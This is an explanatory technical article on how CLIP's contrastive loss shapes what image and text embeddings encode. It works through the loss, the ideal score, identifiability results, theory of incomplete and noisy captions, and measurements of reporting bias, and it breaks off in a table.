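# What CLIP's contrastive training captures of images and captions, and where it fails under distribution shift

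## How CLIP is trained and tested

Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training (CLIP) trains an image neural network and a text neural network together so that an image and its caption receive similar vectors. OpenAI released the first CLIP models in January 2021. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how they were trained on 400 million images, each paired with text that accompanied it on the internet. Most image classifiers of the time chose from a fixed list of object categories and needed labelled examples to add a new one, whereas a CLIP user specifies the categories in words.

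Many groups have since trained their own versions of CLIP. A "CLIP model" here means any image encoder and text encoder trained together with a contrastive loss on image-caption pairs, and "OpenAI's CLIP" means the original release. The encoders get only these pairs, with no separate labels for objects, colours or drawing styles, so what they learn depends heavily on what the captions mention and which images the collection contains.

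### The contrastive loss

The image encoder *f* takes an image *I* and outputs a vector, the image's embedding. It is usually a vision transformer (ViT), a network that cuts the image into square patches and processes them as a sequence. The name ViT-L/14 stands for a large network of this type with patches of 14 by 14 pixels. The text encoder *g*, also a transformer, turns a caption *T* into a vector with the same number of entries. Dividing each vector by its own length leaves only its direction:

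$$x = \frac{f(I)}{\lVert f(I)\rVert}, \qquad y = \frac{g(T)}{\lVert g(T)\rVert}$$

The dot product of two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, a number from −1 to 1. A CLIP model compares an image with a text only by this cosine similarity.

Training proceeds in batches. A batch of *N* pairs yields *N* image embeddings and *N* text embeddings, and so a table of *N*² similarities, in which the true pairs lie on the diagonal. The loss is low when each diagonal entry stands well above the rest of its row and column. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, give the formula, which with *N* for the batch size is

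$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the normalised embeddings of the *i*-th image and its caption, and *j* runs over the batch. The first fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption for image *i*, out of all *N* captions. The second is the probability of the right image for caption *i*, out of all *N* images. The logarithm of a probability near 1 is near 0, so confident correct matches add almost nothing to the loss. The factor 1/(2*N*) averages over the 2*N* terms.

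The number *t*, often called the logit scale, multiplies every similarity before the exponential. The temperature is 1/*t*. Training adjusts *t* together with the encoder weights. Radford and colleagues started the temperature at 0.07, so *t* began at about 14, and they capped *t* at 100.

A batch of three invented pairs shows the arithmetic. Suppose the encoders give these similarities:

| | "a dog in the snow" | "a wolf in the snow" | "a green chair" |
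|---|---|---|---|
| photo of the dog | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| photo of the wolf | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| photo of the chair | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

With *t* = 10, the first row becomes 3.0, 2.5 and 1.0. The exponentials are 20.1, 12.2 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum gives the probabilities. The same steps for the other rows complete the table:

| | "a dog in the snow" | "a wolf in the snow" | "a green chair" |
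|---|---|---|---|
| photo of the dog | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| photo of the wolf | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| photo of the chair | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.77 |

The negative logarithms of the diagonal entries are 0.56, 0.50 and 0.26, which average 0.44. Working down the columns instead of along the rows gives 0.51, 0.51 and 0.31, which also average 0.44, so the loss is 0.44. Assigning equal probability to all three options would give a loss of log 3, or 1.10.

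With *t* = 100 and the same similarities, the dog photo's own caption gets a probability of 0.993 and the loss drops to about 0.002. A larger *t* also concentrates learning on the wrong captions most similar to the image, because training pushes an image away from each wrong caption in proportion to that caption's probability. The wolf caption pushes on the dog photo about 4.5 times as hard as the chair caption does at *t* = 10, and about three million times as hard at *t* = 100. Small ranking errors also produce a larger loss. If the dog photo were closer to the wolf caption than to its own by 0.05, the loss for its row would be 1.05 at *t* = 10 and 5.0 at *t* = 100. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) found that lowering the cap on *t* to 20 substantially reduced the accuracy of a CLIP variant they trained on 15 million pairs.

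The loss penalizes confusion between two similar pairs only when both are in the same batch. Without the wolf pair, the only wrong caption for the dog photo would be the chair's, and embeddings that recorded only "animal, snow" would be enough to tell the two captions apart. OpenAI used batches of 32,768 pairs, which makes similar pairs more likely to appear together but does not guarantee any particular one. The loss also treats an image and a caption from different pairs as a mismatch, even when two dog photos have interchangeable captions. Zhai and colleagues call this assumption "noisy and imperfect".

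SigLIP, a variant from the same researchers, replaces the competition within rows and columns with a separate yes-or-no decision for each image-text pair, computed with a sigmoid function and a learned bias. It did better than the original loss at small batch sizes and about equally well at large ones. For both losses, increasing the batch size beyond around 32,000 brought little further improvement.

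### Zero-shot classification

A trained CLIP model can classify images without any labelled examples of the task, a procedure called zero-shot classification. For example, to classify a photograph of a quiche as quiche, pizza or durian, the user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a quiche", and the text encoder turns the three texts into embeddings. If the photograph's similarities to them are 0.29, 0.24 and 0.17, the model chooses quiche, the most similar class. Changing *t* affects how confident the answer looks but not which class the model chooses.

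These short texts are called prompts, and their wording affects accuracy. Captions in the training data are rarely single words, and a class name alone can be ambiguous, since "crane" can mean a bird or a machine. Radford and colleagues raised accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test with 1,000 classes of photographs, by 1.3 percentage points by writing "a photo of a" before the class name. Averaging the text embeddings of 80 differently worded prompts for each class added another 3.5 points. A zero-shot score therefore depends on the image encoder, the text encoder and the wording of the prompts, and any of them may be the cause when a model fails on a class.

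OpenAI's best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without labelled examples, compared with the previous best of 11.5%. PE-Core-bigG, a much larger model trained on 5.4 billion image-text pairs, has since reached 85.4%, according to OpenCLIP's *open clip torch* page.

### Captions from the web

Most captions in public training sets are alt-text, which a web page supplies in case an image cannot load or a visitor uses a screen reader. People write alt-text for many purposes, including search engines, and the results look little like careful description. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) shows an armchair shaped like an apple captioned "Green Apple Chair", a dog rolling in the snow at sunset captioned "sun snow dog", and a pink photograph of Tokyo captioned "pink, japan, aesthetic image". Captions like these leave out most of what the picture shows, including the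 dog's colour and what it is doing.

OpenAI never released the 400 million image-text pairs it used to train CLIP, so outside researchers cannot check what they contain, and much of the research on CLIP's training data has turned to public substitutes. According to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), OpenAI searched for pairs whose text matched one of about 500,000 queries and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query to cover many concepts.

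Conceptual 12M (CC12M) is the smallest of the commonly used training sets. Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues (2021) collected its 12.4 million image-caption pairs by loosening the filters used for an earlier, cleaner set of 3.3 million. Captions average 20 words but vary widely. One is "Hand holding a fresh mangosteen"; another, for a jellyfish, is a string of hashtags followed by wallpaper keywords and signs of the zodiac. Two annotators rated how well 100 captions fitted their images, and 76.6% were good or perfect, compared with 90.3% reported for the earlier set. The team replaced people's names with a placeholder, which appears in about a quarter of the captions, so a model trained on CC12M has little chance to learn to recognize particular people by name.

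LAION, a volunteer research organisation, works at a much larger scale. In *LAION-400M*, Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) took images and alt-text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and dropped texts of fewer than five characters and very small image files. They then ran OpenAI's CLIP on each remaining pair and discarded those with a cosine similarity below 0.3. LAION-5B followed with 5.85 billion pairs, of which the 2.32 billion in English are called LAION-2B. Its threshold for English was 0.28, and across all languages the similarity filter removed about 90% of some 50 billion candidates. The filter will probably discard a matching pair that OpenAI's CLIP scores poorly, so models trained on LAION data inherit some of the original model's weaknesses.

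To train on these sets, researchers mostly use OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of the training code. When both were trained on the same 15 million Flickr photographs, the OpenCLIP developers' model reached 32.7% on ImageNet and OpenAI's reached 31.3%. The LAION-5B team later trained models on LAION-400M that matched or came close to OpenAI's CLIP on a broad range of tests. With such reproductions, researchers can run controlled experiments in which they remove some of the pairs, retrain, and compare the results.

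CLIP-family encoders are now often used as components of larger systems. Qin and colleagues call CLIP arguably the default vision component of multimodal language models, which take images as well as text. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL starts from the weights of SigLIP 2, the successor to SigLIP, and trains them further, according to *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). *Granite Embedding Vision R2* (2026) describes a search model for document pages that also uses a SigLIP 2 encoder, but without the layer that pools an image into one vector. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) attached 70 vision encoders to each of three small language models and found that SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP, another CLIP family, consistently ranked at the top. With one of the language models, the best SigLIP 2 encoder averaged 55.0 over eleven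 tests and OpenAI's CLIP averaged 49.8, though CLIP used a much lower image resolution. A multimodal model can also work without a separate encoder. The 12-billion-parameter model in *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) feeds raw image patches into the language model through a single small projection, while the other sizes use frozen vision encoders.

### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested on. A clear example is an ordinary classifier trained on ImageNet photographs and tested on pencil sketches of the same 1,000 classes. Qin and colleagues trained a standard ViT-L/14 CLIP model on 2.2 billion image-text pairs from the web. It correctly classified 78.0% of ImageNet's test photographs, 71.5% of those in ImageNet-V2 (a newer collection gathered to resemble the original), and 67.1% of the sketches in ImageNet-Sketch.

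CLIP was trained on image-caption pairs from the web rather than on ImageNet, so a test set that differs from ImageNet may not be a distribution shift for CLIP. Sketches, for example, are a shift only to the extent that CLIP's hundreds of millions of training pairs lack them, and those pairs may include many. Radford and colleagues found that OpenAI's CLIP lost far less accuracy on shifted test sets than ImageNet classifiers did, but that comparison alone cannot show how much of the difference came from a better way of learning and how much from a wider range of training images.

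### Linear probes and sparse autoencoders

Zero-shot accuracy shows how well a model performs with given prompts. To find out what an embedding contains, researchers often train a linear probe. They freeze the image encoder, compute embeddings for a set of labelled images, and fit a classifier that scores each class by a weighted sum of the embedding's entries. They then measure the classifier's accuracy on images not used in fitting. If a probe for colour succeeds, colour can be read linearly from the embedding.

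A successful linear probe shows that the image features contain some information, but not that the model uses it when comparing the image with a text. Radford and colleagues found that on most datasets, zero-shot classification scored 10 to 25 percentage points below a linear classifier trained on the same model's features. The image encoder therefore records some information that the prompts don't pick up. A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the features may contain the information in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

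A probe can test only for properties that somebody thought to label. Sparse autoencoders start without labels. Such a network learns a large dictionary of directions $v_k$ and rewrites each embedding *z* as a sum of a few of them:

$$z \approx \sum_{k} u_k v_k, \qquad \text{with most } u_k = 0$$

The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct its input accurately from few active features. A researcher looks at the images that activate a given feature most strongly and tries to name what they share, such as snow, stripes or printed text. Many of these autoencoders work on the encoder's internal activations rather than its final output, but the method is the same.

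When Qin and colleagues replaced the original activations of a ViT-B/32 model with an autoencoder's reconstruction, which loses some information, ImageNet accuracy fell from 68.8% to 67.5%. They also cite Papadimitriou and colleagues, who trained autoencoders on image and text embeddings together and found that most features responded to only one of the two. Judging whether a feature has a clear meaning is harder. Qin and colleagues score features by how similar the images that activate them are to one another, but they measure that similarity with OpenAI's CLIP, so the score would rise if CLIP wrongly rated two images as similar.

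## What the contrastive loss can recover from image-caption pairs

Researchers can mean different things when they ask whether a CLIP model recovers the "semantic content" of an image. Some mean everything that a person could describe, such as the objects, their colours and sizes, the background and the camera angle. A multimodal language model needs all of this to answer arbitrary questions about a picture. Others mean only the content that stays stable across settings. A classifier that has to recognise dogs in both photographs and pencil sketches does better with an embedding that ignores the drawing style. Still others mean binding, which is how the parts go together. An embedding could record "red", "blue", "car" and "dog" without recording whether the car or the dog is red.

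The goals of full coverage and stability can conflict. An embedding that omits drawing style falls short of the first but suits the second. Whether the contrastive loss serves a given goal depends on what lowers the loss, which we can work out from the score a perfect model would give each image-caption pair.

### The ideal score

Write $\phi(I,T)=t\,x\cdot y$ for the score of image *I* and caption *T*, the cosine similarity multiplied by the logit scale. In a very large batch, the sum over captions in the loss approaches *N* times the average over captions drawn at random from the whole training distribution. After subtracting log *N*, the half of the loss that picks a caption for each image becomes

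$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{e^{\phi(I,T)}}{Z(I)}\right],\qquad Z(I)=\sum_{T'}p(T')\,e^{\phi(I,T')}$$

where the expectation runs over true pairs. The score implies a prediction of which captions go with the image, $q(T\mid I)=p(T)\,e^{\phi(I,T)}/Z(I)$. Substituting it splits the expression in two:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(T\mid I)}{p(T)}\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(T\mid I)}{q(T\mid I)}\right]$$

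The left term depends only on the data. It is the negative mutual information between images and captions, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. The right term is an average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only when the prediction *q* matches the true distribution of captions for every image. *Expressivity In Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Stuart and Wolf, 2026) writes the full CLIP loss as a constant plus the average of two such divergences, one for predicting captions from images and one for predicting images from captions.

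Setting *q* equal to *p* gives the best score for this direction:

$$\phi(I,T)=\log\frac{p(I,T)}{p(I)\,p(T)}+a(I)$$

The term *a*(*I*) can be any function of the image, because adding the same number to every caption's score does not change which caption scores highest. An appendix to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) derives the same form. The other half of the loss, which trains the model to pick an image for each caption, leaves a free term *b*(*T*) instead. A score that is optimal in both directions needs *a*(*I*) = *b*(*T*) for every possible pair, so both must equal the same constant. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (2024) states this result for the symmetric loss that CLIP uses.

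The ideal score is therefore the logarithm of how much more often an image and a caption occur together than they would by chance. This equals $\log\,p(T\mid I)/p(T)$, so in zero-shot classification the caption with the highest ideal score is not always the most likely one. Suppose that 30% of durian photographs have the caption "fruit" and 20% have "durian", while "fruit" makes up 1% of all captions and "durian" 0.01%. The ratios are 30 and 2,000, so an ideal model scores "durian" higher, although "fruit" is the more likely caption.

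No trained model reaches this score exactly. *A Probabilistic Model Behind Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) points out that the log ratio is minus infinity for pairs that never occur together, while a similarity function such as the cosine has a limited range. It also cites evidence that approximating mutual information more closely does not seem to improve representations. The formula still helps identify which information can lower the loss.

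### Four images and two captions

Suppose a dataset has four equally common images: a red car, a blue car, a red chair and a blue chair. The only captions are "a car" and "a chair", and one caption in ten names the wrong object. A car photograph has the caption "a car" with probability 0.9, while half of all captions are "a car". The ratio of these probabilities is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and its logarithm is 0.59. For the wrong caption, "a chair", the ratio is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and its logarithm is −1.61.

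| | "a car" | "a chair" |
|---|---|---|
| red car | 0.59 | −1.61 |
| blue car | 0.59 | −1.61 |
| red chair | −1.61 | 0.59 |
| blue chair | −1.61 | 0.59 |

The rows for the two cars are identical, so the ideal score does not depend on colour. An image encoder can give both cars the embedding (1, 0) and both chairs (−1, 0), and the text encoder can do the same for their captions. With *t* = 1.10, the scores are 1.10 for matches and −1.10 for mismatches, each 0.51 higher than the corresponding entry in the table. This model reaches the lowest possible loss even though its embeddings do not encode colour.

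A model that does record colour can do equally well. Let the red car be (0.8, 0.6), the blue car (0.8, −0.6), the red chair (−0.8, 0.6) and the blue chair (−0.8, −0.6), and leave the captions at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). With *t* = 1.37, the scores are the same as before. A linear probe could read colour from the second entry of the image embedding, but that entry doesn't affect the scores because it is zero in both caption embeddings. When captions never mention an attribute and it is unrelated to anything they do mention, the loss neither rewards nor penalises encoding it. Whether the encoder keeps it depends on the network, its starting weights and the embedding size.

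Real captions sometimes mention colour, so the ideal score depends on it, because "a red car" goes with red cars more often than with blue ones. But recording colour may lower the loss only slightly. If captions always name the right object, telling cars from chairs lowers the loss by log 2, or 0.69. If one caption in twenty also gives the colour, recording colour lowers the loss by a further 0.05 × 0.69, or about 0.035. A perfect model would still record colour, but a model with limited capacity or training time may learn other features instead. Similarly, the ideal score separates "a red car and a blue dog" from the caption with the colours swapped, but learning this binding of colours to objects lowers the loss very little when batches seldom contain both captions.

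### What a limited embedding size adds

The derivation allowed any score, but a CLIP model must compute its scores from the dot product of two vectors. Stuart and Wolf proved that, under mild conditions, two separate encoders can still approximate any joint distribution of images and captions as closely as desired, if the embeddings can have as many dimensions as needed and the temperature is adjustable. A sum of products, each a function of the image times a function of the caption, can approximate a continuous function of both, and a dot product is such a sum. The temperature must be adjustable because cosines lie between −1 and 1, while the log ratio may need a wider range.

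Their theorem gives no limit on how many entries are necessary, and a small example shows that the number can exceed the dimension of the data. Replace the image and the caption by single numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$ between −1 and 1, each uniformly distributed, and let their log ratio be

$$\cos(\pi(x_1-x_2))+\cos(2\pi(x_1-x_2))$$

up to a constant. Each cosine of a difference expands into two products, cos·cos plus sin·sin, so embeddings with four entries reproduce the score exactly. With one, two or three entries, some error remains that no encoder and no temperature can remove, however large the networks are. The data have only two dimensions in total.

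The embedding of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 has 768 entries, so its table of scores for any collection of images and captions is a sum of at most 768 such products. Nobody has shown how many the log ratio of web images and captions would need. If it needs more than 768, the model has to blur some distinctions, and minimizing the loss will tend to preserve the distinctions that matter for many pairs. Stuart and Wolf's results also concern only what the architecture can represent, not whether training finds it.

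### Identifiability

The ideal score describes image-caption pairs. To study properties such as colour or shape directly, theorists assume that hidden factors generate both the image and the caption, then ask whether the learned embeddings determine those factors. A factor is identifiable if every optimal solution of the training problem determines it, up to some stated ambiguity. Without such a guarantee, two models could reach the same loss even though only one records the factor, as with the two models of cars and chairs.

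In *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023) recall a 1999 result that nobody can recover hidden factors from observations alone when an unknown nonlinear process has mixed them. A second view of the same scene, such as a caption, can help if the two views share some factors and differ in others.

"Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning" divides the hidden factors behind an image-caption pair into groups. Content is identical in the image and the text. Style appears in both, but its value in the text is a randomly altered version of its value in the image. Other factors belong to only one side, such as camera noise in the image or phrasing in the text. The paper's theorem is that the optimal encoders recover the content as a block, meaning the embedding is an invertible function of all the content factors together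 and depends on nothing else. For example, if the content is size and horizontal position, the embedding might store their sum and their difference. Both factors can be recovered from the embedding, but neither has its own entry.

The theorem assumes continuous factors and an embedding with exactly as many entries as content factors. In simulations that met these conditions, Daunhawer and colleagues trained a regression to predict each group of factors from the embeddings and reported R-squared, the share of a factor's variation that the regression explains. R-squared for content was at least 0.95 in every variant of the simulation. For style, it was 0.00 when all factors were independent, 0.56 when factors within the same group were correlated, and 0.87 when content partly determined style.

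They also rendered images of coloured objects and paired them with text descriptions. Each description gave the object's shape and position correctly but took its colour name from one of three palettes, chosen at random, so the name only loosely matched the colour in the image. The encoders recorded shape and position well once the embeddings had about four dimensions, and colour too when they had more. The ideal score implies this result, since even an unreliable colour name carries some information about the image. They conclude that, without a limit on capacity, contrastive learning can encode any shared factor, including those that the text states unreliably.

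### A model of incomplete and wrong captions

*On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to flawed captions. In its model, semantic factors *s* cover whatever a person could describe, such as shape, size and colour. The factors $m_I$ cover image-specific detail such as camera noise, and $m_T$ cover text-specific detail such as writing style. The image is a smooth, invertible function of *s* and $m_I$, so it contains every semantic factor in full. The caption is a smooth, invertible function of $m_T$ and a reduced, partly altered copy of *s*.

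Captions can describe an image imperfectly in two ways. Under selection bias, they omit some of its semantic factors. Under perturbation bias, some of the factors they do express have a nonzero probability of being given a random wrong value. For example, an image of a large black cat might have shape, size and colour as its semantic factors. If captions express only shape and colour, selection bias has removed size. If colour is also subject to perturbation bias, the caption might be "A cat that is red color". Shape is the only factor that captions always express correctly, so it is the retained factor.

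Cai and colleagues let the semantic factors depend on one another in any way, whereas Daunhawer and colleagues allowed content to influence style but not the reverse. They do, however, assume that the selection is the same for every pair. Web captions mention colour in one case and omit it in the next, and Cai and colleagues leave such random omissions to future work. They also set aside the ambiguity of images with several objects, so their theorem does not address binding.

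Their analysis replaces the CLIP loss with a simpler objective, called a surrogate:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(I)-g(T)\rVert-\tfrac12\big(H(f(I))+H(g(T))\big)$$

The first term is the average distance between the embeddings of an image and its caption. *H* is entropy, a measure of how widely the embeddings spread. Minimizing the expression pulls true pairs together and spreads each set of embeddings as evenly as possible over the available space, a unit cube with one dimension for each retained factor.

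According to the theorem, the image and text embeddings at any global minimum of the surrogate depend only on the retained factors. They also determine those factors locally almost everywhere, so a small change in the retained factors changes the embeddings. Omitted factors, unreliable factors and details specific to the image or the text have no effect once the retained factors are fixed.

### Why the theorem holds

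The proof first shows that the surrogate cannot fall below zero, because distances are never negative and the maximum entropy on a unit cube is zero, reached by the uniform distribution. Cai and colleagues then construct a pair of encoders that reaches zero by extracting the retained factors and rescaling them to a uniform distribution. Every optimal pair must therefore reach zero, so it must give each image the same embedding as its caption and spread the embeddings evenly over the cube.

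When the embeddings of each image and its caption agree exactly, they can encode only the retained factors. If camera noise alters an image but not its caption, the caption's embedding stays the same, so the image's embedding must too. The same applies to the cat's size, which captions never mention. Captions can mention colour, but the same black cat could be captioned "black cat" in one pair and "red cat" in another, and both captions would need the same embedding as the image. The text encoder must therefore ignore the colour word, and the image encoder must ignore the cat's colour.

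Spreading the embeddings uniformly over the cube keeps the encoders from discarding the retained factors as well. A constant embedding would give perfect agreement, but it would occupy a single point of the cube. More generally, an encoder that mapped the retained factors to fewer dimensions over any region with positive probability would put positive probability on a set with zero volume, which a uniform distribution cannot do.

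This last step guarantees only local recovery. Cai and colleagues give a counterexample with two retained factors, both uniform between 0 and 1. The encoder wraps the square of possible values twice around a disc and then reshapes the disc into a square. The result is uniform and the surrogate is zero, yet two values of the second factor that lie 0.5 apart get the same embedding. Cai and colleagues claimed in an earlier version of their paper that the embedding determines the retained factors globally, but the revised version claims only local recovery. Daunhawer and colleagues use the same proof strategy, so their statement that the embedding is an invertible function of the content also needs an additional condition.

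### What follows for full coverage and for stability

Cai and colleagues draw the corollary that if captions state every semantic factor and never make mistakes, the embeddings recover all of those factors in the local sense. Collecting more pairs of the same kind does not make up for captions that omit factors or contain mistakes, because the theorem already assumes unlimited data. For example, a billion captions that never mention texture are no better for recovering it than a million.

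The other corollary is that if captions omit or misstate exactly the factors whose distribution changes between training and testing, the embeddings depend only on the stable factors. Someone who wants a classifier to ignore drawing style could therefore remove words such as "sketch" and "photo" from the captions, although the embeddings would then capture fewer factors.

In both cases an omitted factor may remain predictable. If captions give an object's position but not its colour, and objects on the left are usually red, a probe can guess the colour from an embedding that depends only on position. The theorem rules out any additional dependence on colour, but not this correlation. Deleting an attribute from the captions therefore does not guarantee that later predictions will be free of it, which matters for sensitive attributes and for anyone relying on the method for stability.

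A larger uncertainty is whether the theorem describes CLIP at all. Cai and colleagues show that the surrogate is not the large-batch limit of the CLIP loss and state that the two may have different minimizers. The difference matters little for factors that captions always omit, because both objectives let an encoder ignore them. It can matter a great deal for factors that captions sometimes misstate. In the example of the cars and chairs, one caption in ten named the wrong object, but the ideal score for the CLIP loss still depended on the object. The surrogate requires exact agreement, so the encoder must discard any factor that captions misstate even occasionally. CLIP's loss requires only that the right caption score higher than the others, and a usually correct word helps with that. The theorem is therefore a better guide to how CLIP handles missing information than to how it handles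 noisy information.

### Controlled tests

Cai and colleagues tested these predictions on data with known factors, in three settings that range from pure numbers to rendered scenes. The numerical simulation used 10 semantic factors, plus 5 specific to images and 5 specific to text. Random invertible networks turned these factors into artificial images and texts. The researchers varied which semantic factors the text omitted or altered, trained a pair of encoders for each case, then trained small networks to predict every factor from the embeddings.

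When the semantic factors were independent, R-squared was close to 1 for retained factors and close to 0 for the rest. In one run that combined both biases, the text omitted two of the ten factors and altered two others. Predicted from the image embeddings, the six retained factors scored 0.96 to 0.99 and the other four scored 0.01 or less. With the same training procedure but correlated factors, the retained factors scored 0.99 and the omitted and altered ones scored between 0.57 and 0.68.

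On new tasks, captions that included more semantic factors improved the embeddings' predictions on data like the training data. When the distribution of two factors was distorted at test time, captions that omitted or altered certain factors led to better classification than full captions, consistent with the corollary on stability.

MPI3D-Complex is a set of 460,800 small photographs showing every combination of seven independent factors. The team treated object colour, shape, size, camera height and background colour as semantic, and the object's horizontal and vertical position as image-specific. They wrote captions from templates, starting with colour alone and adding one factor at a time. Probes predicted the factors in the captions well and the omitted ones poorly. In a separate test with captions that mentioned only colour, embeddings with two to four dimensions were enough to predict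 colour almost perfectly. The omitted factors stayed hard to predict at every embedding size tried, so spare capacity alone did not lead these encoders to record them.

Causal3DIdent consists of rendered scenes of an object, such as a teapot or a dragon, under a coloured spotlight in front of a coloured background. Some factors influence others; for example, the object's position partly determines its colour. Only the shape was predictable when captions gave only the shape, but colour became partly predictable when captions also gave the horizontal position, even though no caption mentioned colour. The object's rotation, which no caption mentioned either, remained hard to predict. Contrary to the theorem, the text embeddings retained some information about which sentence template the caption used. The theorem assumes continuous factors, and the choice of template is discrete. Daunhawer and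 colleagues had found the same exception.

These tests differ from CLIP training in ways that favour the theorem. In all of them, Cai and colleagues used within-modality negatives, so the loss also pushed images away from other images and texts away from other texts. CLIP compares images only with texts. Pushing images apart directly is close to what the surrogate's entropy terms do, so the experiments resemble the surrogate more than CLIP does. Cai and colleagues also fixed the temperature at 1, far higher than in the training of OpenAI's CLIP.

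The tests of perturbation bias are weaker evidence than those of omission. The Causal3DIdent test replaced every unreliable factor with a random value in every caption, which left almost nothing about those factors for any loss to learn. The MPI3D-Complex test did so with probability 0.9. Size has two possible values in that dataset, so captions gave the right one 55% of the time. A realistic error rate would be far lower, and the ideal score suggests that CLIP would then keep the factor. None of these experiments used captions from the web, and the paper's comparison of released OpenCLIP models with LAION captions cannot isolate the effect of omission.

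### Captions that describe different parts of an image

Correct captions of the same image can mention different things. *SmartCLIP* (Xie et al., 2025) gives the example of a teddy bear photograph with the captions "A very cute teddy bear holding a pen" and "A stuffed bear that is sitting in a chair". The paper argues that aligning the image with both captions can make the model discard information about the pen and the chair, because only the bear appears in both captions.

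That argument fits an objective that requires exact agreement better than it fits the CLIP loss. If bear, pen and chair each have their own dimension, an image embedding that contains all three equally has a cosine similarity of 0.82 with a caption embedding for bear and pen, and with one for bear and chair. If the image embedding contained only the bear, both similarities would fall to 0.71. Keeping all the concepts therefore brings the image closer to both captions. A short caption still can never match the full image perfectly, and this difference in information content may also contribute to the modality gap.

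SmartCLIP uses a mask to handle captions that describe only part of an image. A small additional network reads the caption's embedding and outputs a list of zeros and ones, which keeps some entries of the image embedding and sets the others to zero. The loss then compares the caption with only the selected entries. If a caption mentions a bear and a pen but not the chair in the image, the mask should select the entries for the bear and pen. The entry for the chair can then remain in the image embedding without lowering the similarity. A penalty on the number of selected entries keeps that number small.

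Xie and colleagues prove that the optimum of an idealized version of the contrastive loss recovers the block of factors behind each caption, as well as the unions and intersections of these blocks. For example, if one caption mentions a bear and a pen and another mentions a bear and a chair, their union gives bear, pen and chair. Their intersection gives the bear alone, even if no caption mentions only a bear. The proof requires that every selection of concepts can occur with every kind of image content, a condition that Xie and colleagues acknowledge may fail when some images have few captions.

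They tested the method by fine-tuning OpenAI's CLIP on about a million pairs from ShareGPT4V, a dataset with long, detailed captions. They measured retrieval accuracy, the share of images for which the model ranks the right caption first. With a ViT-B/16 model, accuracy on ShareGPT4V's test images rose from 78.2% to 98.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data reached 94.1%, so most of the gain came from the data.

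Short captions are a better test of the mask, because fine-tuning on long captions tends to reduce accuracy on short ones. With a ViT-L/14 model, ordinary fine-tuning reduced accuracy on COCO's short captions from 56.1% to 37.9%, while SmartCLIP raised it to 66.0%. Long-CLIP, an earlier method for long captions, reached 62.8%. SmartCLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 75.3% to 72.5%, which the paper attributes to the mismatch between long training captions and ImageNet's short class names.

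## Which concepts captions mention and which ones CLIP recognises

To tell whether CLIP loses an attribute because captions omit it, we need to measure how often real captions omit it. Two measures of this can give opposite answers. *Caption frequency* is the share of all training captions that mention a concept. *Mention rate given presence* is the share of images showing the concept whose captions mention it.

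Suppose a dataset has a million image-caption pairs. A thousand of the images show a zebra, and 950 of their captions mention it. Something brown appears in 400,000 images, and 20,000 of their captions include the word "brown".

| | Images that show it | Captions that mention it | Caption frequency | Mention rate given presence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zebra | 1,000 | 950 | 0.095% | 95% |
| brown | 400,000 | 20,000 | 2% | 5% |

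"Brown" is 21 times as common in captions as "zebra", but captions are 19 times as likely to mention a zebra when the image shows one as they are to mention brown when the image shows something brown. If captions mention only what is in the image, a concept's caption frequency equals the share of images that show it multiplied by how often captions mention it when it is shown. A concept can therefore be rare in captions because few images show it or because people seldom mention it when they see it.

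In the theorem of Cai and colleagues, selection bias depends on mention rate, and an omitted attribute has a mention rate of zero however many images show it. The CLIP loss depends on both a concept's mention rate and how many images show it. In the large-batch limit, if a concept affects nothing else in the caption, learning to detect it lowers the loss by the mutual information between its presence in the image and its mention in the caption. In the example, this reduction is 0.019 for brown and 0.007 for zebras, although 400 times as many images show something brown.

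### How often people mention what they see

It is hard to measure how often captions mention what an image shows, because this requires labelling the image independently of its caption. *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research* (2015) gives a rough estimate from 500 exhaustively labelled Flickr photographs. On average, a photograph contained 8.04 main objects and its caption named 2.7 of them, or about a third.

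Researchers call this gap reporting bias. CLIP's loss does not separate whether a concept is in the image from whether a person would mention it. *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (2015) describes an image classifier that estimates the two separately, which improved both classification and captioning.

In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) argue that people leave details out of captions because of how they communicate. Someone with a photograph of two pets will write "a cat and a dog" rather than "a cat left of a dog", because the reader has no reason to care which animal is on the left. People omit exact counts, things that are absent and what happened before or after the picture for the same reason. To measure how rare such language is, the team searched LAION-2B's captions for keywords, then checked 100 matches of each type by hand to estimate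 how many described the image. They also tested five sizes of OpenCLIP model on multiple-choice questions about each type.

| | Estimated share of LAION-2B captions | OpenCLIP accuracy | Chance |
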